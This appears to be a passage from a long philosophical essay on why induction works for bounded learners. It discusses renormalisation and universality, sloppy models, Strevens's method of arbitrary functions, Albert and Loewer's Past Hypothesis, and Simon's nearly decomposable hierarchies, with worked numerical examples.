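However, some small details become more important at larger scales. If two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 0.01, it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. After twenty rounds, their means differ by about ten standard deviations. To predict the totals, a learner can ignore nearly everything about the original distribution, but it needs a very accurate estimate of the mean.

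### Fluids and magnets

The cumulant rule relies on the copies being independent. Physicists developed renormalisation mainly for critical points, where even distant parts of a system are strongly correlated. When liquid water and steam are in equilibrium in a closed vessel, they have different densities. The difference shrinks as the temperature rises, and disappears at about 647 kelvin. For carbon dioxide the critical temperature is about 304 kelvin. Just below it, the difference follows a power law:

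density of liquid − density of vapour ∝ ((*T*c − *T*)/*T*c)^β

Here *T* is the temperature and *T*c is its critical value. A magnet also has a critical temperature, at which it loses its magnetisation. If its atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetisation follows the same law with the same exponent β. Physicists call this agreement between very different materials universality.

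In *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017), the philosopher Robert Batterman reproduces values of β from 1971, which are 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for a theoretical model of such magnets. Later work puts both at about 0.33. At that value, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the difference in density, or the magnetisation, by about a fifth. Batterman also places superfluid helium in this class, but physicists now assign it to another because its order has a different symmetry. β also depends on the number of dimensions, and is 1/8 for a flat magnetic film.

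Universality is useful for induction. In 1945, the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted density against temperature for eight fluids, dividing each quantity by its value at the fluid's critical point. All eight fell on the same curve. Someone with a ninth fluid of the same sort could measure its critical temperature and density, then use the curve to find its density at other temperatures.

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of "spins" that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, which makes them more likely to do so. Kadanoff proposed dividing the grid into blocks, replacing each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members do, and shrinking the new grid back to the original spacing. In Batterman's illustration, 81 spins become nine. The next step is to find the interaction strengths, called couplings, that best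 describe the new grid. Batterman admits that this is partly an art with no explicit recipe.

At the critical temperature, patches of up spins contain patches of down spins, which contain smaller patches of up spins, and so on, so the picture looks much the same after each round. Adding a coupling between second neighbours changes the critical temperature but not β, because the coupling's other effects shrink with each round. The Ising model has only two relevant parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field.

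We can calculate exactly what happens to a single line of spins with no external field when we keep only every second spin. The correlation between neighbours changes from *c* to *c*², so a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.81, and after five rounds to about 0.03. The correlation shrinks in this way at any temperature above absolute zero, so the line has no critical point at those temperatures. On a flat grid, each spin has neighbours in two directions and order can survive. The number of dimensions therefore matters at large scales, even though most other details do not.

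### Sloppy models

Few systems outside physics allow a calculation like this. A group around the Cornell physicist James Sethna looked for a way to measure the same effect in any model with adjustable parameters. They use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. If the model gives observation *x* the probability *P*(*x*) when its parameters are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the entries of the matrix are

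*g*ᵢⱼ = −Σ *P*(*x*) × ∂² log *P*(*x*) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

where the sum runs over all possible observations. For *N* flips of a coin whose chance of heads is *p*, the matrix is a single number, *N*/(*p*(1 − *p*)). A hundred flips of a fair coin give 400, and one over its square root, 0.05, is roughly the accuracy with which those flips reveal *p*.

When a model has several parameters, each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that combination affects the observations. Sethna's group call combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. If only the sum of two parameters affects the data, for example, their difference has an eigenvalue of zero. We can't learn the difference from such data, but we also don't need it to predict more data of the same kind. In some models that Machta and colleagues examined, the smallest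 eigenvalues were at least ten billion times smaller than the largest, so measuring the sloppiest combinations would take at least ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest ones equally precisely.

They mainly wanted to know how these hierarchies arise, and they started with a model of diffusion in which particles hop along a line. At each step a particle stays put or moves to one of the six nearest sites, and seven parameters set the rates. All the particles start at one site, and the observer counts how many are at each site some time later. After one step, the counts determine every parameter equally well, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. Over the next six steps, the eigenvalues spread across many orders of magnitude. The largest corresponds to the rate at which particles appear or disappear, which can differ from zero because the seven parameters don't have to add up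 to one. The next corresponds to the average drift, and the one after that to the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the particles spread out.

These three numbers appear in the standard diffusion equation. The remaining combinations control the skewness, kurtosis and finer features of the particles' distribution. At late times, the eigenvalues for drift, diffusion, skewness and kurtosis change roughly as *t*^0.5, *t*^−0.5, *t*^−1.5 and *t*^−2.5, where *t* is the number of steps. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the importance of skewness, relative to the diffusion constant, by 0.71 and that of kurtosis by a half, the same factors as in the cumulant example.

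Machta and colleagues also studied an Ising model on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters, one for the external field and twelve for couplings between nearby spins. They left the model unchanged and coarsened the observations by hiding some of the spins. First they kept only the spins on the black squares of a checkerboard, then half of those, and so on. The two largest eigenvalues, which belonged to the field and to the distance from the critical temperature, barely shrank, while the others shrank steadily with each round. They used a renormalisation argument to show that the relevant parameters are exactly the ones whose eigenvalues do not shrink in this way.

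In both models, the typical sloppy hierarchy appeared only after coarsening. Machta and colleagues add that no such hierarchy can be expected when experiments measure the parameters one at a time. A system's sloppiness therefore depends partly on what people observe.

Another technical worry is that the eigenvalues depend on the choice of parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that changing the unit of one rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues without affecting any prediction. A suitable change of parameters could even make all the eigenvalues equal. They therefore consider the set of all predictions the model can make, and measure its width in each direction. In sloppy models these widths, like the eigenvalues, fall off roughly geometrically, so the set resembles a ribbon, much longer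 than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. The sequel *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) finds that relevant and irrelevant directions behave differently under coarsening, whichever parameters one uses.

Dropping unimportant combinations of parameters can make a complicated model much smaller. Transtrum and colleagues describe a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 29 equations and 48 parameters. Researchers reduced it to six equations and 12 parameters by repeatedly pushing the least important combination to its limit and dropping it. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions.

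Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, offer an explanation for why sloppiness is so common. Suppose a model predicts a smooth curve over time, meaning that the curve equals a power series *a*₀ + *a*₁*t* + *a*₂*t*² + … with no coefficient larger than 1 in size. For times between −*T* and *T*, with *T* below 1, the first *N* coefficients determine the curve to within *T*^*N*/(1 − *T*). If *T* is one half, the first ten coefficients determine the whole curve to within about 0.002, even if the model has a thousand parameters, so most combinations of those parameters can have hardly any effect on it. The explanation doesn't depend on a wide gap between fast and slow processes, and Quinn and colleagues report that a sloppy model of a biological network stays sloppy when all its rates are set to one.

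But a learner cannot always ignore most of the parameters in a sloppy model. Quinn and colleagues note that the standard model of the early universe is sloppy, yet measurements of the cosmic background radiation are precise enough to determine all of its parameters.

### Choosing what to average

Renormalisation shows what survives a given way of summarising a system, but someone has to choose the summary, and that choice can determine whether the result is predictable. Batterman remarks that it almost doesn't matter which averaging scheme one uses near a critical point. This may be true of sensible schemes for magnets, but it isn't true in general. Suppose independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.1, and we repeatedly summarise them in groups of three. If we replace each group with its majority value, the chance of a 1 falls to 0.028 after one round and about 1 in 60,000 after three,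 so a learner who always guesses 0 will almost always be right. If we instead replace each group with a 1 when it contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 otherwise, the chance of a 1 rises to 0.24 after one round and 0.499 after three. Details drop out under both rules, but under the second a learner ends up predicting little better than chance.

The rescaling is also a choice. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing it leads to different fixed points, the Lévy stable laws. For example, dividing the sum of two copies by 2 instead of √2 leaves the Cauchy distribution unchanged. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The average of a million independent Cauchy measurements is exactly as scattered as a single measurement, so averaging doesn't help. The median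 works well, but the learner has to know to use it.

Disordered systems are harder still. Spin glasses are magnetic alloys, such as copper with a little manganese, in which some pairs of atomic spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions, with no regular pattern. At low temperatures the spins freeze in directions that look random. Their average over a large block is then close to zero, so Kadanoff's majority rule discards the order. Physicists detect that order by comparing two copies of the same sample.

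One number can describe the couplings between spins in an ordinary magnet, but in a spin glass every pair of spins has its own coupling. A coarse description can replace these couplings with a probability distribution. This may be enough to predict how a typical sample responds to a magnetic field, but not which way the spins in a particular region will freeze. According to one leading theory, a slight change in the couplings rearranges the frozen spins over long distances, so small details matter more at larger scales. Physicists still disagree about the structure of the frozen state in three dimensions.

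Transtrum and colleagues identify a similar obstacle in biology. Renormalisation relies on symmetries, such as a system looking the same at different scales, and biochemical networks mostly lack them. Sethna's methods can still simplify such networks, but they start from an existing detailed model.

### What does universality explain?

Philosophers disagree about why a model as crude as Ising's can explain how real fluids behave. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the model explains this behavior because we can show why the details that distinguish it from real fluids are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them.

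Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, replies that their account threatens to collapse into the common-features account they reject. He also argues that it cannot handle an apparent asymmetry, since we use the model to explain the fluid and not the other way round. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger likewise thinks that the explanation lies in the shared features, dimension and symmetry. Batterman replied in 2017 that citing these two features does not explain why they matter and others do not. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who said that a computer large enough to solve the quantum equations might produce the right exponent without helping anyone understand why it depends only on dimension and symmetry.

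Philosophers also disagree about which calculation explains universality. Alexander Franklin argues that Kadanoff's blocks fail to explain it, but that a version of renormalisation based on field theory succeeds. Batterman objects that the field-theoretic version assumes what it should explain, because it starts from an intermediate-scale description that already has the right symmetry and omits the microscopic differences. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalisation cannot, at least by itself, answer the questions that Batterman and Rice use it to answer.

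Batterman's demand seems right for induction. Carbon dioxide and xenon have countless similarities and differences. Someone who has measured β for one can infer its value for the other only if the differences don't affect β, and a list of shared features does not establish that, which is the same problem that grue posed. But the critics also have a point, because the proof that details are irrelevant relies on something the systems share. In the standard cases, the systems consist of many similar parts that interact mainly over short distances. Details are therefore irrelevant because of other regularities, and they might matter in a world without those regularities.

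### Is nature simple, or only the parts that scientists study?

Transtrum and colleagues raise the possibility of a selection effect, in which people notice the subjects where simple theories work and avoid the rest. They suggest that macroeconomics would fail if everyone's breakfast strongly affected the economy each day and breakfasts followed no pattern. Similarly, a cell in which hundreds of parameters each controlled something different and important would discourage anyone from modelling it. They also offer another explanation, that such a cell would be hard to evolve.

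For much of physics, the selection effect is an unlikely explanation. The central limit theorem holds whether or not anyone finds the totals interesting. Away from critical points, ordinary matter can be divided into blocks larger than the typical distance over which its parts are correlated. These blocks are nearly independent of one another, so something like the cumulant calculation applies to quantities such as their total energy.

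The long list of sloppy models is weaker evidence. Scientists wrote those models and chose the data, often smooth curves over time, and the theorem that Quinn and colleagues describe shows that smoothness alone can produce the hierarchy. More importantly, the Fisher information matrix measures sensitivity only to the parameters a model has, so it can't show whether the real system is sensitive to something the model leaves out. A fairer test would use systems that nobody had picked for their patterns. Cellular automata make this possible because researchers can list all the simple rules.

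Induction could still work for bounded learners despite a selection effect, since they need only enough predictable large-scale quantities to live by and some way of finding them. But this is a much weaker claim than the view that small details drop out at large scales, and success with some quantities would then give little assurance about new ones. In the atmosphere, for instance, small-scale disturbances can spread to large scales and spoil a forecast.

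Even the best cases depend on an assumption about probability. The cumulant rule requires independent copies, and the Ising model assigns a probability to every arrangement of spins. Molecules that follow exact laws are not random in this way, and some arrangements of the air in a bottle would send nearly all of it into the left half a moment later. The details of the arrangement don't affect the pressure only if such arrangements hardly ever occur, and the laws of motion alone do not guarantee that they are so rare.

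## The view that high-level regularities come from probabilities over starting conditions

Gresham's law is a generalisation in economics. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. Economists might use it to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when paper money flooded the economy. In 1997, the philosopher Jerry Fodor used such laws to raise a puzzle, which is the subject of Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009). Money can be gold, paper or an electronic record, so two instances of the law may have almost nothing in common physically. Yet if physics is complete, every economy, organism and mind consists of particles that obey only the laws of physics. Fodor could not see how the "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings" of those particles kept producing the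 same patterns. He thought this was almost as hard to explain as why anything exists at all.

Renormalisation solves much of the puzzle for magnets and fluids, which consist of many similar parts. It is unlikely to work for markets or for populations of foxes and rabbits. The philosopher Harjit Bhogal, in Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), calls its prospects in population ecology slim at best. Another possible answer is that high-level patterns hold because the starting conditions that would break them are improbable, like the rare arrangements of molecules that would send nearly all the air in a bottle to one side.

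### Why extra laws don't help

Fodor thought the laws of psychology and economics were basic facts about the world, in addition to the laws of physics. Loewer finds this immensely implausible, and his argument is roughly this.

1. Imagine two worlds with exactly the same particles and the same complete laws of physics. In one world Gresham's law is an extra, irreducible law, and in the other it isn't.
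2. Physics fixes what the particles do, so people hoard gold on the same occasions in both worlds.
3. The worlds also agree about what would have happened in other physically possible circumstances, such as whether Germans would have hoarded gold if their government had printed less paper money.
4. Two economists who draw the same conclusions from the same data, but disagree about whether irreducible laws exist, will predict equally well in either world.
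5. The extra law therefore does no work. At most, it might affect what would happen if the laws of physics were different, which nobody can test.

The argument assumes that physics is complete, which some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, doubt. If physics is complete, the argument seems decisive for induction, because a learner's success depends on what happens in its world, and the extra laws don't change what happens. Loewer concludes that any solution to Fodor's puzzle must come from the laws of physics and the arrangement of physical facts.

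### A wheel of fortune

In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens begins his solution with gambling devices. A wheel with equal numbers of red and black sections comes up red about half the time, even though the wheel is practically deterministic and different croupiers spin it at different speeds. Strevens explains this with the method of arbitrary functions, which Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré developed in the nineteenth century and Eberhard Hopf refined in the 1930s.

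Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the wheel turns at a steady speed for a fixed time and then stops. As the speed increases from 0 to 20, the outcome alternates between red and black, with red from 0 to 1, black from 1 to 2, and so on. One croupier prefers fast spins, with a probability density of *v*/200 at speed *v*.

1. The chance of a speed between *k* and *k* + 1 is (2*k* + 1)/400.
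2. Adding this up over the red bands (*k* = 0, 2, 4, …, 18) gives 190/400, so the chance of red is 47.5%.
3. If the wheel turns for ten times as long, each band is a tenth as wide, and the same sum gives 49.75%.

A croupier with the opposite preference, whose density falls steadily from 0 to 20, gets red 52.5% of the time with the wide bands and 50.25% with the narrow ones. If the density varies by no more than 10% within each pair of neighbouring bands, the chance of red is within 2.5 percentage points of a half, whatever the density looks like on a larger scale.

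Strevens calls a mechanism microconstant if the same proportion of starting conditions in every small range leads to a given outcome. If a third of the wheel's sections were red, the proportion leading to red would be a third, and so would the chance of red for nearly any smooth distribution of speeds. The method fails for a croupier skilled enough to keep every spin within a range of speeds that gives red. Hopf pointed out that the smoothness requirement gets weaker as the speeds increase, and in the limit any distribution with a density will do. Strevens replies that real croupiers can't spin a wheel infinitely fast, so the speeds they actually use must still be smoothly spread.

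Microconstancy can also make successive outcomes independent. If we plot the speeds of two spins on the two axes of a graph, the outcomes form small blocks of four equal squares, for red-red, red-black, black-red and black-black. When the joint density is nearly flat across each block, all four pairs are about equally common. The speeds can be strongly correlated, for example if a tired croupier spins slowly both times, but the colours remain independent unless the first speed determines the second to within about the width of a band.

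### From rabbits to populations

In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), Strevens applied these ideas to gases and ecosystems. He calls the parts of such a system "enions", so a molecule is an enion of a gas and a rabbit is an enion of an ecosystem. *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos* outlines his method, enion probability analysis, which has three steps.

1. For each enion *e*, find the probability *P*(*y*ₑ | *X*) that it ends up in state *y*ₑ, given only the macrostate *X* of the whole system.
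2. If the enions' fates are independent, multiply these probabilities to get the probability of each complete microstate.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the microstates that belong to some macrostate *Y*.

The result is *P*(*Y* | *X*), a law that relates macrostates to later macrostates without any other information about the microstate. It is a probabilistic version of the rule *G* that coarse-level prediction requires.

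For example, suppose each rabbit has a 5% chance of dying each month, deaths are independent and no rabbits are born. In a population of 1,000, the number of deaths will be between about 36 and 64 in 95% of months. In a population of 100,000, it will be between about 4,860 and 5,140. Someone who knows only the size of the population can therefore predict its decline quite precisely, even though each death depends on where the rabbit was when a fox came past.

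Strevens's chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection uses the same reasoning to explain why a standard model of predators and prey works. If *x* is the number of rabbits and *y* the number of foxes, the Lotka–Volterra equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *Rx* − *Pxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *Qxy* − *Sy*

The constant *R* is the rate at which rabbits reproduce and *S* is the rate at which foxes die. We can think of a fox searching for food as drawing balls from an urn. The urn has one ball for each patch of land, pink if the patch contains a rabbit and white if it is empty. A fox's chance of a meal is then proportional to the number of rabbits, and the total number of meals is proportional to *xy*.

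The populations balance when *x* = *S*/*Q* and *y* = *R*/*P*. Suppose *R* and *S* are both 10% a month, and a poison kills an extra 2% of each species a month. *R* then falls to 8% and *S* rises to 12%, so the populations balance with a fifth more rabbits and a fifth fewer foxes than before. Strevens says such simple models rarely predict actual numbers well, but they correctly predict that a general poison tends to raise the proportion of prey.

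### Can interacting parts be independent?

Strevens raises several objections to his own explanation. One is that old and sick animals are more likely to die than others. If the mix of ages and states of health stays constant, an average death rate is good enough. Otherwise, ecologists can count the young, old and sick animals separately, and these counts are still high-level facts.

A rabbit's position is harder to deal with. A rabbit near a hungry fox is in more danger than one far away, and population models don't include each rabbit's position. Strevens argues that tiny disturbances quickly change where an animal wanders, so over time similar animals spend about the same proportion of their lives in danger. This sensitivity to small disturbances therefore helps make the population's fate predictable, even though it makes an individual's fate hard to predict. He doesn't claim that sensitivity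 is enough by itself.

The most serious objection is that the fates of animals in an ecosystem do not look independent. A fox that has just eaten one rabbit is less likely to eat another, and animals constantly affect one another's movements. Strevens thinks the first effect is small in a large population. For the second, he distinguishes causal independence from statistical independence. If two tossed coins collide in mid-air, the collision can change how both land, yet under a wide range of conditions knowing how one landed doesn't help predict the other. He argues that encounters between animals mostly work the same way.

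This is a good reply to the claim that interaction must destroy independence, but the population-level law needs the remaining correlations to be very small. If the correlation between any two rabbits' deaths is ρ and each dies with probability *p*, the variance of the proportion that dies in a population of *N* is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*

For 100,000 rabbits with *p* at 5% and ρ at zero, the standard deviation is 0.07 percentage points. If ρ is just 0.01, it is about 2.2 points, and adding more rabbits hardly reduces it. A monthly death rate of 3% or 7% would then not be unusual.

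Unlike collisions between coins, an epidemic or a hard winter creates such correlations. Ecologists can add the weather to the macrostate and treat the deaths as independent given the weather, but this only helps if they know which shared causes to include and can measure them. The *Notes* also point out that ecosystems are never completely isolated, and describe Strevens's derivation for rabbits as sketchy. Independence is an even less plausible assumption for markets, where a rumour can make thousands of people sell at once. Strevens offers the method as one of several tools for explaining high-level patterns, and suggests that in social systems it may explain only some of the background conditions.

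### The beginning of the universe

Strevens's method needs a smooth distribution of starting conditions for each kind of system. Loewer, following the philosopher David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000), uses a single distribution for the whole universe. Their proposal combines three assumptions.

1. The Past Hypothesis: the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. A macrostate's entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the volume of microstates it contains, so this one contains only a minute share of all the possible microstates.
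2. The statistical postulate: the probability is uniform over the microstates in that macrostate.
3. The dynamical laws: these determine how each microstate develops.

Together, they give a probability to every event that physics can describe. If the laws are deterministic, the probability that condition *F* leads to result *G* is the volume of starting states that lead to *F* and then *G*, divided by the volume of those that lead to *F*. Loewer replies to Fodor that lawlike patterns in economics or biology hold because this package makes them highly probable. Gresham's law would hold because most of the starting states that lead to a flood of bad money also lead people to hoard the good money soon afterwards.

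The statistical postulate makes it very unlikely that all the air in a bottle will be in one half. For a hundred molecules, each equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all of them are in the left half is less than one in 10³⁰. For all the molecules in a litre of air, it is about one in 10 to the power 7.5 × 10²¹.

The Past Hypothesis is meant to support inferences about the past. Most microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a smaller cube ten minutes later. But the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so most of those microstates also come from a smaller cube ten minutes earlier. Without a further assumption, a uniform probability over present microstates would imply that the ice had probably formed by itself out of warmer water, and that any photograph of a larger cube was a fluke. The Past Hypothesis adds the assumption that the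 universe began with low entropy, which makes it much more probable that the ice melted from a larger cube.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to whole histories, which makes learning impossible. This view gives equal weight only to starting states, which all evolve under the same laws. Vast numbers of starting states therefore share the same large-scale history, and the past can be evidence about the future.

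But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the choice of variables. For example, a distribution that is uniform in speed isn't uniform in the square of speed. Physicists use positions and momenta, partly because the classical laws of motion preserve volume in those variables. This makes the choice natural but doesn't prove that it is right. Loewer's proposal also remains mostly unproved outside thermodynamics. In his 2009 paper he claims only "the beginning of an account", and says that nobody has any idea how physics makes even a simple law of genetics true.

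### The conspiracy problem

In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen worried that laws in biology and economics would require a "conspiracy" among particles. The laws of physics allow microstates in which every fox turns left whenever a rabbit is on its right, and others in which people spend their gold and hoard their paper money. For a high-level regularity to hold, many physically different systems must all be free of such arrangements of particles.

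Callender and Cohen argued that Albert and Loewer's package does not fully solve the problem. One reason for doubt is that foxes and banks make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. We therefore learn little about most microstates of a bank by showing that most microstates of a gas behave normally.

Callender and Cohen's own solution changes what counts as a law. According to the best system account, which the philosopher David Lewis popularized, laws are part of whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with information. They do not force events to happen. Callender and Cohen let each science have its own best summary, in its own vocabulary. Gresham's law can then be a law because it belongs to a good summary of economic events, and nothing has to make the particles conform to it.

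This account removes the idea that particles must obey two separate sets of laws, but it does not explain why economic events have a short and informative summary. It also offers little help to a learner, who has observed only past events, because the best summary covers future events too.

### Bhogal's explanation

Bhogal thinks that many answers to Fodor explain the wrong thing. Citing the exact starting state of the universe would be like explaining a hundred heads in a row by listing the forces on each coin, which would leave the run looking like a fluke. He has a similar complaint about explaining high-level laws one at a time, and illustrates it with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's example of a record of births in London on which boys outnumbered girls every year for 82 years. Tracing the physical details of every conception would not show that this was more than a gigantic coincidence.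 Bhogal also rejects the suggestion that we see high-level regularities because we couldn't exist without them, since people could exist without the regularities of microeconomics.

His own explanation starts from the fact that there are so many properties, including strange ones like grue, that some will appear in simple generalisations whatever the world is like. Sciences ignore most of these properties because they are not "natural". Bhogal suggests that a high-level property is natural partly because of the role it plays in regularities. On one version of this view, natural properties form clusters whose members explain one another. For instance, preferences help to explain demand, and demand helps to explain prices. We should therefore expect regularities among natural properties, because a property without them would not count as natural.

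Bhogal considers the objection that this makes regularities too easy to come by. He accepts that the objection would be fair against an explanation of why fundamental physics is regular, but he thinks high-level properties are different because nothing picks out a special set of them in advance.

His argument may well explain why some high-level regularities exist, but it does much less to explain why bounded learners succeed. In a pseudorandom world, every stretch of history matches the generator's output for the right key, but no feasible learner could use that property to predict. For induction to work, some useful regularities must continue to hold and must involve properties that learners can detect. The large number of properties doesn't guarantee either condition.

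### Stable patterns without governing laws

In *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, Filomeno asks whether the method of arbitrary functions could work in a world where nothing governs what happens. He imagines a system in which each state is independent of all the earlier ones. He argues that pure randomness would scatter nearby starting conditions among the different outcomes at least as well as the chaotic laws in Strevens's examples do. Randomly chosen starting conditions would also almost certainly form a smooth distribution over many trials. A physical symmetry, such as equal sections on a wheel or the sameness of space in every direction, would then fix the proportions of outcomes. Filomeno calls the resulting stability "statistical necessity" and thinks it might replace the physical necessity that philosophers often attribute to laws.

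He admits that he may not have avoided laws entirely, because the symmetries have to persist and it is unclear whether they could do so without some constraint on how the system develops. This seems a serious gap. A wheel has to keep its shape and colours from one spin to the next, which it would not do if each state of the world were independent of the last. A learner in such a world could at best discover long-run frequencies, and would have no reason to expect the table in front of it to be there a moment later. Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence was meant to justify that expectation.

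### Does the assumption explain success or restate it?

An assumption about starting conditions explains nothing if it only means that the observed patterns are likely to continue. The assumption that the wheel's speeds are smoothly distributed clearly means more than that. It doesn't refer to colours, and people can check it by measuring speeds. It is also much weaker than the conclusion, because croupiers with very different habits all produce the same frequencies.

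Strevens uses an example with urns to show what such an explanation adds. In each of two universes, people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red and half white. About half the balls they draw are red in the first universe, but by a fluke 90% are red in the second. A learner in the second universe would confidently expect the next 500 draws to be about 90% red and would probably be wrong. The record of draws doesn't reveal the fluke, but the contents of the urn and the way people draw from it do. Similarly, knowing how a wheel turns speeds into colours gives us a reason to expect the same frequency when a new croupier takes over.

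However, Strevens admits that a probability distribution over starting conditions only moves the problem back a step, because the distribution itself needs explaining. He replaces it with a claim about frequencies, that the actual speeds are smoothly distributed in nearly all long series of spins. The *Notes* similarly suggest that we don't need true probabilities over speeds, as long as the pattern of speeds is disorderly enough and would also have been in other circumstances.

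Either version still depends on how we measure speed. We could invent a scale that stretches the red bands and squeezes the black ones until red covers 90% of it. If speeds were spread evenly on that scale, red would come up 90% of the time. The method therefore assumes that starting conditions are smooth in ordinary variables such as speed, which is a claim about the world. It also assumes that they will still be smooth tomorrow. Hume's challenge applies to that assumption too, and it is no easier to answer for speeds than for colours.

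The statistical postulate is harder to defend than the assumption that croupiers' spins are smoothly distributed, because the universe began only once, so nobody can compare many starting states. Its support comes from the patterns it is supposed to explain. In thermodynamics this is acceptable, since one assumption accounts for how gases spread, ice melts and coffee cools, and physicists can calculate some of the results. Nobody has done anything similar for money. Until someone shows, without relying on economics, that most of the relevant microstates lead people to hoard gold, attributing Gresham's law to the postulate adds little to the observation that people hoard it.

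## The view that locality and hierarchy keep the necessary models small

Strevens's method works best when rabbits live and die almost independently, and works poorly when parts strongly affect one another. Another view allows strong interactions as long as each thing interacts directly with only a few others, which is called locality. The view usually adds hierarchy, meaning that things consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and so on, with stronger interactions within each part than between parts. In such a world, a learner could study one part at a time with a small model, however big the world was.

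### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) makes the classic case for hierarchy with the example of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning while they work. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, only the unit he is working on falls apart.

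Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part.

1. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million.
2. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he gets through each without a call about 90% of the time.
3. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

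Simon's shortcut counts five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take ten. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000, which doesn't affect the point that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Simon therefore expected most complex things in nature to be hierarchies, but he warned against taking his own figure seriously as an estimate for evolution.

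The story explains why things might have parts, but it doesn't show that the parts work separately. In a running watch, each gear turns the next, so jamming one stops them all. A learner can study one part at a time only if the parts interact weakly.

### Heat flow between rooms

Simon illustrates weak interactions with a building that has perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

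We can work this out for two rooms with two cubicles each, all in a row, with temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂ in the first room and *T*₃ and *T*₄ in the second. Suppose that a difference of one degree across a partition changes the temperature on each side by 1 degree per hour, and that the same difference across the wall between the rooms changes it by 0.01 degrees per hour. The average temperature *A* of the first room then follows

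d*A*/d*t* = 0.005 × (*T*₃ − *T*₂)

This equation still mentions individual cubicles, so the averages do not yet have a law of their own. But the difference between two cubicles in the same room halves about every 21 minutes. After a few hours, *T*₂ is very close to *A*, and *T*₃ is very close to the second room's average, *B*. From then on,

d*A*/d*t* ≈ 0.005 × (*B* − *A*)

and the difference between the rooms halves about every 69 hours. One thermometer per room is now enough to predict the temperature everywhere. In the earlier notation, φ replaces the cubicles with room averages, and the last equation gives the rule *G*. The error is small, since cubicles in the same room go on differing by only about half a percent of the difference between the rooms.

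Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. Ando and Simon prove the general theorem in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). If the links between groups of variables are weak enough, each group at first behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the groups affect one another only through one aggregate variable each. A long-run model of a building with 100 rooms of 100 cubicles each then needs 100 numbers instead of 10,000. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois 1975) shows how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strength of the links.

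Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all imaginable systems. He thinks they are common in nature, partly because strong bonds get used up. An atom can form only a few strong chemical bonds, and once a water molecule has formed, only weaker forces are left to act between it and its neighbours. Breaking a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond between molecules. Similarly, electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel in large bodies, so gravity matters more between planets.

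Simon calls the general idea the "empty world hypothesis", meaning that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. It resembles Russell's postulate of separable causal lines, but the theorem also specifies which summaries to use and how long to wait before they work. A learner still has to find out which cubicles share a room. Simon mentions an exception in economics, where consumer spending is strongly linked to nearly every industry.

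### Counting parameters

Locality also reduces how much a learner has to discover about a law. A function of *n* on-or-off variables can have a different value for each of their 2^*n* arrangements, so a learner that assumes nothing about the function must find 2^*n* numbers. For 100 variables this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ numbers, which would take about 40 trillion years to measure at a billion per second.

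Now suppose the variables form a ring and the function is a sum of terms, each depending on *k* neighbouring variables. There are *n* terms with 2^*k* values each, so the learner needs at most *n* × 2^*k* numbers. With 100 variables and *k* = 3, that is at most 800.

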